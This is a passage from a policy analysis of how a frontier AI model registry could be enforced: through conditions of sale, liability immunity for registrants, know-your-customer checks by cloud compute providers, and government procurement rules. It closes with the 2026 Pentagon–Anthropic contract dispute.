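However, the pesticide rule on changed composition would be too strict for AI models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update models' weights almost weekly. If every update invalidated the registry entry, most registered models would be unlawful to sell within days. Registering models by family, as McKernon and colleagues propose, avoids this.

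Giving away weights isn't a sale in the ordinary sense, and there is no price to refund. A registration law could cover it by borrowing the word "distribute" from the pesticide statute. Lawmakers could then hold the developer liable, along with any commercial website that hosts the files, much as China makes app stores check AI apps. They should probably exempt companies that only carry the data, as the pesticide and radio rules do, although a pesticide carrier must let officials copy its records. These measures wouldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

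A condition on sale would not cover a bank that downloads weights and runs them itself, or a developer that keeps its model in-house, because neither is selling anything. To cover them, a law would have to forbid unregistered use, as the radio statute does, or unregistered manufacture, as REACH does. For AI, manufacture would mean training, and banning training before registration would require the early filing date that McKernon and colleagues rejected.

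### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publication, including the publication of model weights. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to post encryption software online. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999) that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. On this view, the government can't make a researcher register a model before posting it, any more than it could make an author register a book.

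One reply is that weights are different from source code. Programmers write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which people download mainly to run. Even for code, courts have allowed restrictions aimed at what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the code was speech.

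The usual fear about prior restraint is that a censor will refuse permission. Under registration by disclosure, officials have no power to refuse, and a developer that files may publish. This argument fails if officials can suspend the registration afterwards, so for open-weight models, suspension is the hardest part of the scheme to defend in court. It would also achieve little once copies had spread.

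A cautious legislature could apply the sale ban only to paid access and commercial hosting, and require developers of free weights to file soon after release. This would weaken enforcement somewhat, since failure to file would again be the only offence for free weights. The ban on unregistered sales would be much easier to defend against a free speech challenge. Securities law has long restricted sellers' offers to buyers, which are also speech.

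### Limits on a state's sales ban

Congress could make registration a condition of sale under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives it power over interstate commerce. A single state has less power to do so, because courts also read the clause as forbidding state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. A Texas developer that sells API access nationwide could object that a California ban on selling unregistered models forces it to register even if Texas doesn't require it, and that fifty state registries with different thresholds would be unworkable.

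In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the pork sold there came from other states. A state may set conditions on goods sold within its borders even if producers elsewhere have to change their methods, so long as it doesn't favour its own producers. A challenger can still argue that the burden on trade clearly outweighs the local benefit. That would be difficult to show for a short disclosure form, but easier if fifty states required inconsistent forms.

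The pork case leaves open where an API sale takes place. A state can fairly safely regulate sales to customers with a billing address there. California would be on weak legal ground if it banned a Texan developer from selling to a business in Ohio because Californians might eventually use that business's product.

Congress could also divide the work between federal and state governments by statute. Under the federal pesticide law reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136v*, states may restrict the sale or use of a federally registered pesticide, but they can't permit what federal law prohibits or add their own labelling rules. For AI, developers could file once with a federal registry, and states could ban local sales of any unregistered model that requires registration.

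### Rewarding developers who register

The law could give extra rights to sellers who register, instead of taking rights from those who don't. Ball proposes something like this for frontier developers, but in exchange for certification rather than just disclosure. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over harm other people cause by misusing their models. Ball compares this to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue when the fraudster used a phone.

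The protection doesn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, and a developer loses it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can withdraw it for non-compliance. If the commission revokes the private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses protection, which should discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body. Ball also offers weaker versions. The protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise.

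Granting registered developers immunity from lawsuits over misuse has an advantage over penalties as a way to enforce registration, because nobody has to find the unregistered models. A developer that is sued must show its certificate to claim immunity. If a developer faced a 1% chance each year of a $500 million judgment over misuse, immunity would be worth about $5 million a year, far more than the cost of filling in a form. Immunity would be worth very little if courts would dismiss such claims anyway.

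However, this incentive would leave some victims, such as people who lose money to AI-assisted fraud, with no claim against a protected developer, even a careless one. Ball at least demands a higher standard of care in exchange. Granting full immunity for filing a disclosure form would serve the public poorly, because filing the form doesn't make a model safer. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care would be more proportionate.

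Werbach's tiered scheme applies the same idea to AI agents. Tiers suit this kind of reward because lawmakers can match the protection to what a registrant does. For example, a registrant might earn a small benefit for naming a responsible company and a larger one for carrying insurance. Registration could also make insurance easier to get. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that strict liability, which holds deployers liable however careful they were, will deter the use of agents unless there is infrastructure for managing and insuring the risk. Its design ties each registered system to an identified person or company, and insurers need that information too.

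These rewards would do little to persuade foreign developers to register, since they have no reason to want protection from judgments that nobody can collect. A developer that uses its model only in-house would get no such protection under Ball's scheme. Careless domestic firms are the most likely to respond, because their insurers could offer a lower premium for a registered model and so alert them to the duty to register.

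## The case for making cloud providers check registration

A developer needs an enormous amount of computing power before it has anything to sell, and many developers rent it from cloud providers. The provider therefore deals with the developer months before any buyer does. Because it charges by the hour for each chip, its invoices also show roughly how much computing a customer has used, which buyers never see. Whether the developer must register usually depends on that amount.

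There are also few providers to supervise. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who buy as much computing power as frontier training requires. They expected this to affect only a few customers of a few companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. Newer firms such as CoreWeave now rent out large clusters too, but an agency could probably still inspect every provider of that size each year, whereas it could never inspect every business that buys a chatbot.

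A developer also suffers more when a provider refuses to deal with it than when a buyer does. If a buyer refuses, the developer loses only that buyer's revenue. If its only provider refuses, it can't train or serve the model until it files the form or finds other machines. Egan and Heim add that a provider can cut off rented computing at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after selling it.

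This argument assumes that developers rent their computing, but several of the largest, including Google and Meta, have their own data centres. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) would put the same duties on companies that supply computing only to themselves, so that none could escape by calling its use internal. A company's checks on itself would achieve little, but a named manager could keep a signed log of large training runs for an inspector to compare with the registry. This would work only if inspectors visited, and it amounts to regulating the developer directly, so the case for cloud providers as gatekeepers applies only to developers who rent.

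### What a provider would ask its largest customers

Egan and Heim took the idea of a customer check from banking. The duty to check would begin at a set number of computing operations, initially about as many as it took to train GPT-4, and the government would review this threshold regularly. Providers would track each customer's running total and begin the check before the customer reached the threshold.

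The provider would first collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number. It would identify the directors and anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and check the answers against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. It would then watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, for instance by a customer who claims to be serving a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

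Providers would keep records of whom they served and whom they turned away, but they would report only customers that match a "high-risk" profile. A customer might match because it is on a sanctions list, has strong ties to a country of concern, can't explain where its money comes from, or wants far more computing power than the leading models of the day need.

None of these questions is about registration. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme mainly to show the government who is building advanced AI and to close a gap in export controls. But they also describe the provider as a "natural checkpoint" for later rules that apply above a compute threshold, and a duty to register is such a rule. A legislature would only have to add a question about registration and say what happens if the answer is no.

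A developer could try to avoid the registration check by splitting its training between providers, much as bank customers split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. If the registration threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer could use 6 × 10^25 at one provider and 5 × 10^25 at another. Its total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither provider would have a customer above the threshold. Providers could compare customer lists to detect this, although Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such information.

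It seems simpler for each provider to report customers' usage to the agency and let the agency add it up. If the threshold is T and providers report every customer who uses at least T/k, a developer needs more than k providers to reach the threshold without being reported, because k amounts that are each below T/k add up to less than T. If T is 10^26 and the reporting line is 10^25, the developer would have to spread its training over at least eleven providers, which would be slow and awkward. With a lower line, providers would also report many customers whose models are exempt, so the report should be very short.

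### Securing, recording, verifying and enforcing

Heim and colleagues give providers a broader job, though Egan is among the lead authors, so this isn't an independent endorsement. They compare providers to airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. Providers would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules.

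Securing means protecting the developer's weights, data and methods from theft. It does little to enforce registration, although a provider could confirm what a developer has told the registry about its security. Keeping records means storing data on who used how much computing and when, most of which providers already hold for billing. If investigators later find an unregistered model, they could ask the provider how much computing its developer used. These records would help with the missing-entry problem, which buyers can't solve.

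A provider acting as verifier would confirm that a customer had filed any report the law requires, or that a finished model had the right certificate. As enforcer, it could limit or cut off a customer's computing, refuse to run a model, or switch one off. Heim and colleagues think providers could distinguish large-scale training from running finished models, and measure the computing used, without reading a customer's code or data. They offer the four roles as a starting point for debate. Their examples of refusal concern developers or models without a licence, whereas under a registration law a developer could end the refusal just by registering.

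### Before training and before hosting

A provider could refuse to train a model whose developer hasn't notified the government about it. It could also refuse to host a finished model that isn't in the registry. These refusals happen months apart, sometimes at different companies, and need different legal duties, but proposals often treat them as one.

McKernon and colleagues would require registration only at public deployment, so for cloud providers to refuse to train a model, developers would need a separate duty to give notice before training. The notice could be short, listing the developer's name, the provider, the expected compute and the start date, without predicting the model's capabilities.

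One workable version of the two checks would look like this:

| | Before training | Before hosting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | Who owns the customer? Could the training pass the threshold, counting computing from other providers? What is the receipt number of the notice? | Which model will run here? What is its registry identifier, or where is the signed declaration that it is exempt? |
| Store | Identity documents, chip-hours, receipt number | Identifier or declaration, with the date and result of each registry check |
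| Report | Customers above the reporting line, and training that outgrows its notice | Attempts to host an unregistered or suspended model |
| Refuse | Computing beyond the threshold until the receipt arrives | Service to the public until the developer registers, and after any suspension |

The training check works very well for a careless domestic firm. Suppose its engineers expected to use 8 × 10^25 operations and gave no notice, but the training run needs more. At 9 × 10^25 the provider sends a warning, and the firm files a notice the same afternoon. Training can continue, so thousands of expensive chips don't sit idle. The notice gives the agency a name and a date to follow up, though it doesn't prove that the firm will register the finished model.

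The hosting check is most useful after a suspension. If a developer serves 200 businesses from one provider's machines, the provider can take the model offline for all of them at once, without waiting for each one to refresh its copy of the registry. The law would need the same safeguards here as for suspension through buyers.

The provider is much less able to judge whether a model must be registered at all, because the computing power used to run a model is a poor guide to the amount used to train it. A small model with millions of users can need more machines than a huge one with a few hundred users. A provider that also hosted the training can check its own records, but a developer that trained the model elsewhere could sign a false declaration of exemption.

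Providers usually don't know which model is on a rented machine either, and some sell "confidential" services designed to stop them from looking. If the bank in the third test case ran its open-weight model on rented machines instead of its own, the provider would probably notice nothing unusual. The provider would know which model it was only if the bank had picked it from the provider's catalogue, and in that case the provider would also be a seller, so a condition of sale would already apply.

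Developers can also go abroad. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme's success depends on other countries adopting it. This is clearly true for hosting, because a developer can copy a finished model's files to another country in hours, and API customers may never notice. Moving the training is harder, because the developer has to find a very large cluster elsewhere. Egan and Heim argue that the US has considerable leverage because most cloud providers are American, and a US law could cover those companies' data centres overseas. Such a law would miss a foreign developer that trains and hosts its model with a provider from its own country.

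### Providers that compete with their customers

Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. These cloud companies also build their own AI models. A provider may therefore be tempted to be lenient with a developer it has invested in and to obstruct a rival.

A cloud provider also wants the customer's money, but it would usually lose nothing by insisting on registration, because the customer can file the notice and carry on. This is an advantage over licensing, where a refused customer may have no way to fix the problem. If refusing a customer meant losing the whole contract, it could take a large fine to make a provider refuse. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Suppose a provider would make $15 million of profit on a contract of that size, and inspectors would discover one wrongly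 accepted customer in ten. A provider that cared only about money would then refuse the customer only if the fine were above $150 million.

Developers that compete with their cloud provider need a different protection, because the provider could learn valuable secrets by asking what they are training, how large the model will be and when it will finish. Developers should therefore send the notice straight to the agency and give the provider only a receipt number. The law should also list the permitted grounds for refusal, so that a provider can't delay a rival by repeatedly questioning its documents. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have only a limited effect on competition, because few providers and customers would fall under them. That addresses the concern about compliance costs for small firms, but large providers would still have a conflict of interest when checking their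 rivals.

### The two attempts of 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring customer checks, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces. US companies that rent out basic computing services would have had to find out whether each customer, and everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, was American. If they all were, the provider would have had nothing more to do.

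The provider had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from. It had to verify their identity before opening an account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year it had to certify its checks to the department. It also had to make foreign resellers run similar checks, and drop those that didn't fix their failings.

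Providers also had to tell the department when they had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that the duty also applied when a provider paid for shares in a foreign developer with computing time. The department could order providers to cut off particular foreign customers or whole countries. The proposal set no compute threshold for what counted as a large model and left the technical conditions to later guidance.

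If a registry had existed, officials could have compared these reports with it and questioned foreign developers who were missing. But the rule would not have covered the careless domestic firm. It also didn't require providers to ask customers about registration or to refuse those who hadn't registered.

Industry groups objected to the breadth of the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a covered service was vague enough to include online storage and blogging platforms. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF asked the government to explain how the checks would stop hostile states before it risked the cloud's role in commerce. These are good objections to a rule that checks foreign customers of any size, but they have much less force against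 a registration check on the few customers who buy enough computing to train a frontier model.

Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to come into force in 2024, but the department never brought it into force. As of April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still listed no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024.

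The proposal rested on two executive orders, only one of which is still in force. President Trump signed that one, Executive Order 13984, in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers' use of rented American servers, according to the text on govinfo. It tells the department to propose rules that make providers verify foreign customers' identities, according to the notice reproduced by Justia (2024). In March 2026, a presidential notice in the Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), extended the national emergency behind the order for another year. The duty to report training came from the other order, which Biden issued in 2023.

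So the department could still finish putting the identity checks in place without Congress. It would probably need a new order or a statute to require reports of training. Requiring checks on purely domestic customers would almost certainly take a statute, since the emergency concerns threats from abroad.

California's SB 1047, a frontier-AI safety bill that the state legislature passed in 2024, would have covered domestic customers. It would have placed duties on anyone operating a cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and then assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator would also have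 had to keep records of these steps for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown duty would have given California the technical means for both checkpoints. But the bill didn't require operators to refuse customers who hadn't made a required filing, or to report them without being asked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

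### Bills on remote access to chips

Since then, US lawmakers have dealt with cloud providers mainly through export controls. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet. A rule issued in January 2025 restricted some of these rentals, and its withdrawal appeared to reopen the gap, according to the National Law Review. A year later, the Commerce Department still didn't regard cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

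The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' remote access to restricted chips when the use could pose a serious security risk. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in a Senate committee that August. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. It covers only governments, companies and people from a short list of countries that includes China, and only uses that have already shown a serious risk, such as training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build. The Senate bill's powers would expire after ten years.

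Under either bill, officials might make a foreign customer's cloud access depend on registering its model, at least where they could show a security risk. Neither bill requires cloud providers to check the registry, and neither covers an American company that trains its models in the United States.

On 16 November 2026, the department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced chips, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule's targets as Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities. Earlier in the year, a rule on chip exports to China had required licence applicants to confirm that no prohibited party would get remote access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

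Providers must find out who their customers are to obey a ban on particular customers, so these rules should encourage identity checks that a registration law could reuse. But they also undermine a registry, because a Chinese developer shut out of American clouds will train somewhere else, where no American provider can report it, and may still sell API access to American businesses. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access partly because it would push Chinese developers towards other sources of computing.

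Representative Josh Gottheimer's draft bill of January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have made providers verify the identity of foreign customers and alert the intelligence agencies when an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" used their services. The bill is close to the first half of the 2024 Commerce proposal and likewise leaves out domestic developers.

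The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with Representative John Moolenaar is much weaker. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, says the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar is quoted in it as speaking of requiring providers to verify their users, but the release's description of the bill includes no such requirement. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on 30 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

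Letting providers voluntarily report foreign misuse would do little to enforce registration, but the bill addresses a legal obstacle that any registration law would face. Under current law, providers generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government. The bill would make an exception only for certain foreign entities, so a provider would still take a legal risk by reporting an American firm that was training a huge model without giving notice. A registration law could include a similar exception for all customers above the reporting line, limited to the customer's name, chip-hours and whether it has a receipt.

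## The case for barring unregistered models from government contracts

Governments can refuse to buy unregistered AI models without first passing a law that binds every other buyer. This is probably the easiest way to start. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a ban on unregistered models that would also cover government bodies. They suggested that existing law, such as export controls, might let officials start a registry before any new legislation.

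A general duty to register normally takes a statute, because it applies even to companies that want nothing from the state. A procurement condition binds only those that want to sell to it. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. An agency could therefore create a registry, as well as enforce one, by buying frontier models only from suppliers that provide the entry McKernon and colleagues describe.

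The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many of the US government's shared contracts, has shown how quickly an agency can introduce contract requirements. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA published a draft clause on AI on 6 March 2026, using the process for updating its standing contracts instead of ordinary rulemaking. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that, after two rounds of public comment, GSA set 19 October as the date for the final clause to take effect. That is seven and a half months after the draft, whereas the Commerce Department's proposal for cloud providers is almost three years old and still not in force. But officials can also withdraw a requirement made this way quickly, and GSA's clause is only a policy until the agency puts it through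 formal rulemaking.

### Narrow and broad conditions

A narrow condition would require an agency to buy only registered models. A broad condition would require contractors to use only registered models anywhere in their business, even in work unrelated to the government. An intermediate condition would also cover the models a contractor uses to carry out the contract. An accounting firm that audits a federal department with a registered model but writes its advertisements with an unregistered one would violate only the broad condition.

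The broad condition is in effect the same as the duty on private purchasers, except that the government imposes it by contract on all its suppliers, whatever they sell. Federal agencies spend around $750 billion a year on contracts, so many of the country's largest companies would have to comply. The condition could also cover a bank that has a federal contract and runs an unregistered open-weight model on its own servers, which a condition of sale would not reach.

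GSA first proposed a clause broader than the narrow form, then scaled it back. The March draft covered AI that contractors used in performing a contract as well as AI they provided to the government, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that contractors would have had to disclose those systems. After industry criticism, the October version generally does not cover contractors' internal use, Will reports. A condition on models used anywhere in a contractor's business would presumably meet stronger resistance.

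### From the contract clause to the penalty

Suppose a US department wants to pay a developer $10 million for a year's access to a model. The department would put a clause in the call for bids and the contract requiring any model above the threshold to stay registered for as long as the department uses it. An agency can add such a clause to its own contracts. A clause for the whole government would go into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook that most agencies share.

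The developer would certify in its bid either that the model is registered and give its identifier, or that it is exempt and give its training compute. Unless Congress has required a new certification, federal law allows the officials who write the government's shared procurement rules to add one only with a written justification and the approval of the government's head of procurement policy. This would delay the rule a little but is unlikely to stop it.

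Before signing, the contracting officer would look up the model's identifier in the registry. Officers already search a federal database for excluded suppliers before they award a contract, so the extra check would take minutes. A missing entry is as ambiguous for them as for any other buyer, but they have more ways to resolve it. The department can demand training records as a condition of bidding, which few private customers could. Competitors may also help, because a losing bidder can protest an award to the Government Accountability Office, and a rival AI developer is better placed than most to judge whether a model could have taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

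If the department discovers after the award that the model should have been registered, it can terminate the contract for cause and may recover some of the extra cost of a replacement. It can also end a contract for its own convenience, but then it has to pay for the work already done. For serious misconduct, an agency can give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, then debar it from new contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years.

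Under the False Claims Act, lying about a model's registration status would be much riskier than saying nothing. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm that certified its model as exempt without calculating the compute could be liable. An honest error in the calculation wouldn't make it liable. Private whistle-blowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of what they recover.

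If a court treated the whole $10 million as the loss, the developer would owe $30 million and the whistle-blower would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. A reward that large helps more with the missing-entry problem than any check a buyer can make from outside. The developer's engineers know how much compute the training took, and one of them might well report a false certificate for that much money.

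The threat is weaker than it appears from these figures, however. The department did receive a working model, so a court might put its loss far below $10 million. Prices can also be nominal, as in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages based on that price would not deter a company, although the penalty for each claim would still apply.

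The false statement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if an agency knows of a violation and still pays in full, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material. If a department knew a model was unregistered but kept paying for it because its staff liked it, a later fraud case would be much harder to win.

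### Section 889 and Chinese telecoms equipment

Congress has imposed a broad condition on contractors before. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 targets telecoms and video-surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars agencies from buying this equipment or systems that substantially depend on it. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even if the use is unrelated to federal work. Exceptions include equipment that can't read or redirect the data passing through it.

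A bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already holds and state whether it uses the equipment, but it doesn't have to commission an audit. A contractor that later finds some of the equipment must report it within one business day and describe its response within the next ten business days. Part B binds the company that signs the contract, but not its parent, subsidiaries or subcontractors.

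A registration clause could borrow most of this wording, including the duty to report, which the proposals for private buyers lack. But contractors would find it harder to obey than Section 889, which names the forbidden manufacturers, so that a contractor can check its offices for their labels. An AI model inside an accounting package has no label, and a missing registry entry doesn't prove a breach. As with private buyers, a published list of forbidden models would be easier to follow.

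Section 889 also suggests that a broad condition would lose most of the speed that makes procurement attractive. It took an act of Congress, and Part B came into force two years after the president signed it. Officials published the detailed rules only a month before that. But having a statute helped in court. In 2020, a federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's claim that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it without a trial.

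### Purchasing rules for AI in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act contains the closest existing rule to a registration condition. Public authorities must check the EU database before using a system in most of the Act's high-risk categories, such as one that helps decide who receives welfare benefits. If the system isn't there, the authority may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. The authority must also register its own use. The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

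The EU's ban on public authorities using unregistered high-risk AI systems would catch few unregistered frontier models, because the EU database lists those systems and not the general-purpose models inside them. A benefits office would look up the scoring tool it had bought, not the model the tool's maker had licensed. An authority that uses a chatbot only to draft letters would normally have nothing to look up. Enforcement against the authorities could also be weak, since each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies.

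The US has no federal model registry, so federal purchasing rules don't refer to one. Under those rules, however, agencies ask suppliers for some of the information a registry would collect.

| Rule | Start | Main demands | Refers to a model registry? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, public authorities | 2 December 2027 | Check that a high-risk system is in the EU database, and don't use it if it isn't | Yes, for systems |
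| White House budget office memo on buying AI | April 2025 | Favour American AI, protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier | No |
| White House budget office memo on language models | December 2025 | Obtain documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and summaries of how the model works | No |
| GSA contract clause | 19 October 2026 | Report significant changes for the worse within seven days, and accept government testing and suspension | No |

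Will reports that the GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a language model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. An agency with such a contract could therefore already stop using an unregistered model, though the supplier wouldn't be in breach merely for not registering.

GSA's drafts focused more on where a model comes from. The March text, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and would have banned AI components that foreign entities made or controlled. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft turned the ban into a preference for models from US companies and gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination for cause.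 The same chance would work well for suppliers whose models are missing from the registry.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The US government used its purchasing power against a leading AI developer in 2026, in a dispute unrelated to registration. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

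On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both statements appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth's ban went further than Section 889 because it covered all commercial dealings with the company, not just the use of its products.

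The effects began before any court had ruled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. Mayer Brown (2026) warned defence contractors that agencies and higher-level contractors might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered contracts. So a developer can lose private customers merely because those customers fear for their own federal contracts.

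Anthropic sued in California and won an injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the ban. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, and she rejected a separate claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using Claude. She also noted that officials could enforce a boycott by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it, which would be difficult to prove in court.

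Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Lin struck down the designation under one of them, a statute on national security systems. Anthropic had to challenge the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The law blog Notice & Comment describes that act as rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary ways of ending a contract. In April the court refused to pause the designation, although it thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

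On 25 September, a panel of the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that overly constrained AI models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also held that the act doesn't require a bad motive, and let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

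On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear it.

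A registration condition should be easier to defend in court than either of Hegseth's measures. Officials can check whether a model is registered, while Hegseth's officials relied on their distrust of Anthropic. A developer can also end its exclusion by filing a form. But officials probably couldn't use the 2018 act against an unregistered model, because even the majority read the act as concerning a supplier's power to interfere with how a product works, not a failure to register.

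This advantage disappears if officials can suspend a registration at will. They could suspend a developer they disliked, and a broad contract condition would then make every federal contractor drop that developer's models. Written reasons, advance notice and a quick appeal matter even more here than for private buyers.

### How much revenue a developer would lose

Federal spending on AI is small compared with the revenue of the leading developers. The Brookings Institution counted $675 million in federal commitments to AI contracts in the year to August 2023. Both federal spending and the developers' revenue have grown since then.

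Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. The contract would have been about 0.7% of that, and even the entire $675 million would have been less than 5%.

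The threat of losing even a small contract can still be enough to make a developer register, because the government checks its purchases before it pays. If officials do their job, p and q (the chances that someone notices a breach and acts on it) are both close to 1, so the contract only has to be worth more to the developer than not registering. A $10 million contract is plenty for the careless domestic firm. But a developer determined to avoid later regulation may decide to do without federal customers, and the foreign developer in the earlier test case may have none to lose, particularly if purchasing rules already favour American models.

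A broad condition would cost a developer far more. Anthropic told the court that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". At $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the average yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had a reason to describe the harm as large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

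The government also has to be willing to go without unregistered models. In April 2026, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, while the government was defending its ban on the company in court. If officials make an exception whenever an unregistered model is the best available, developers of the best models will have little reason to register.

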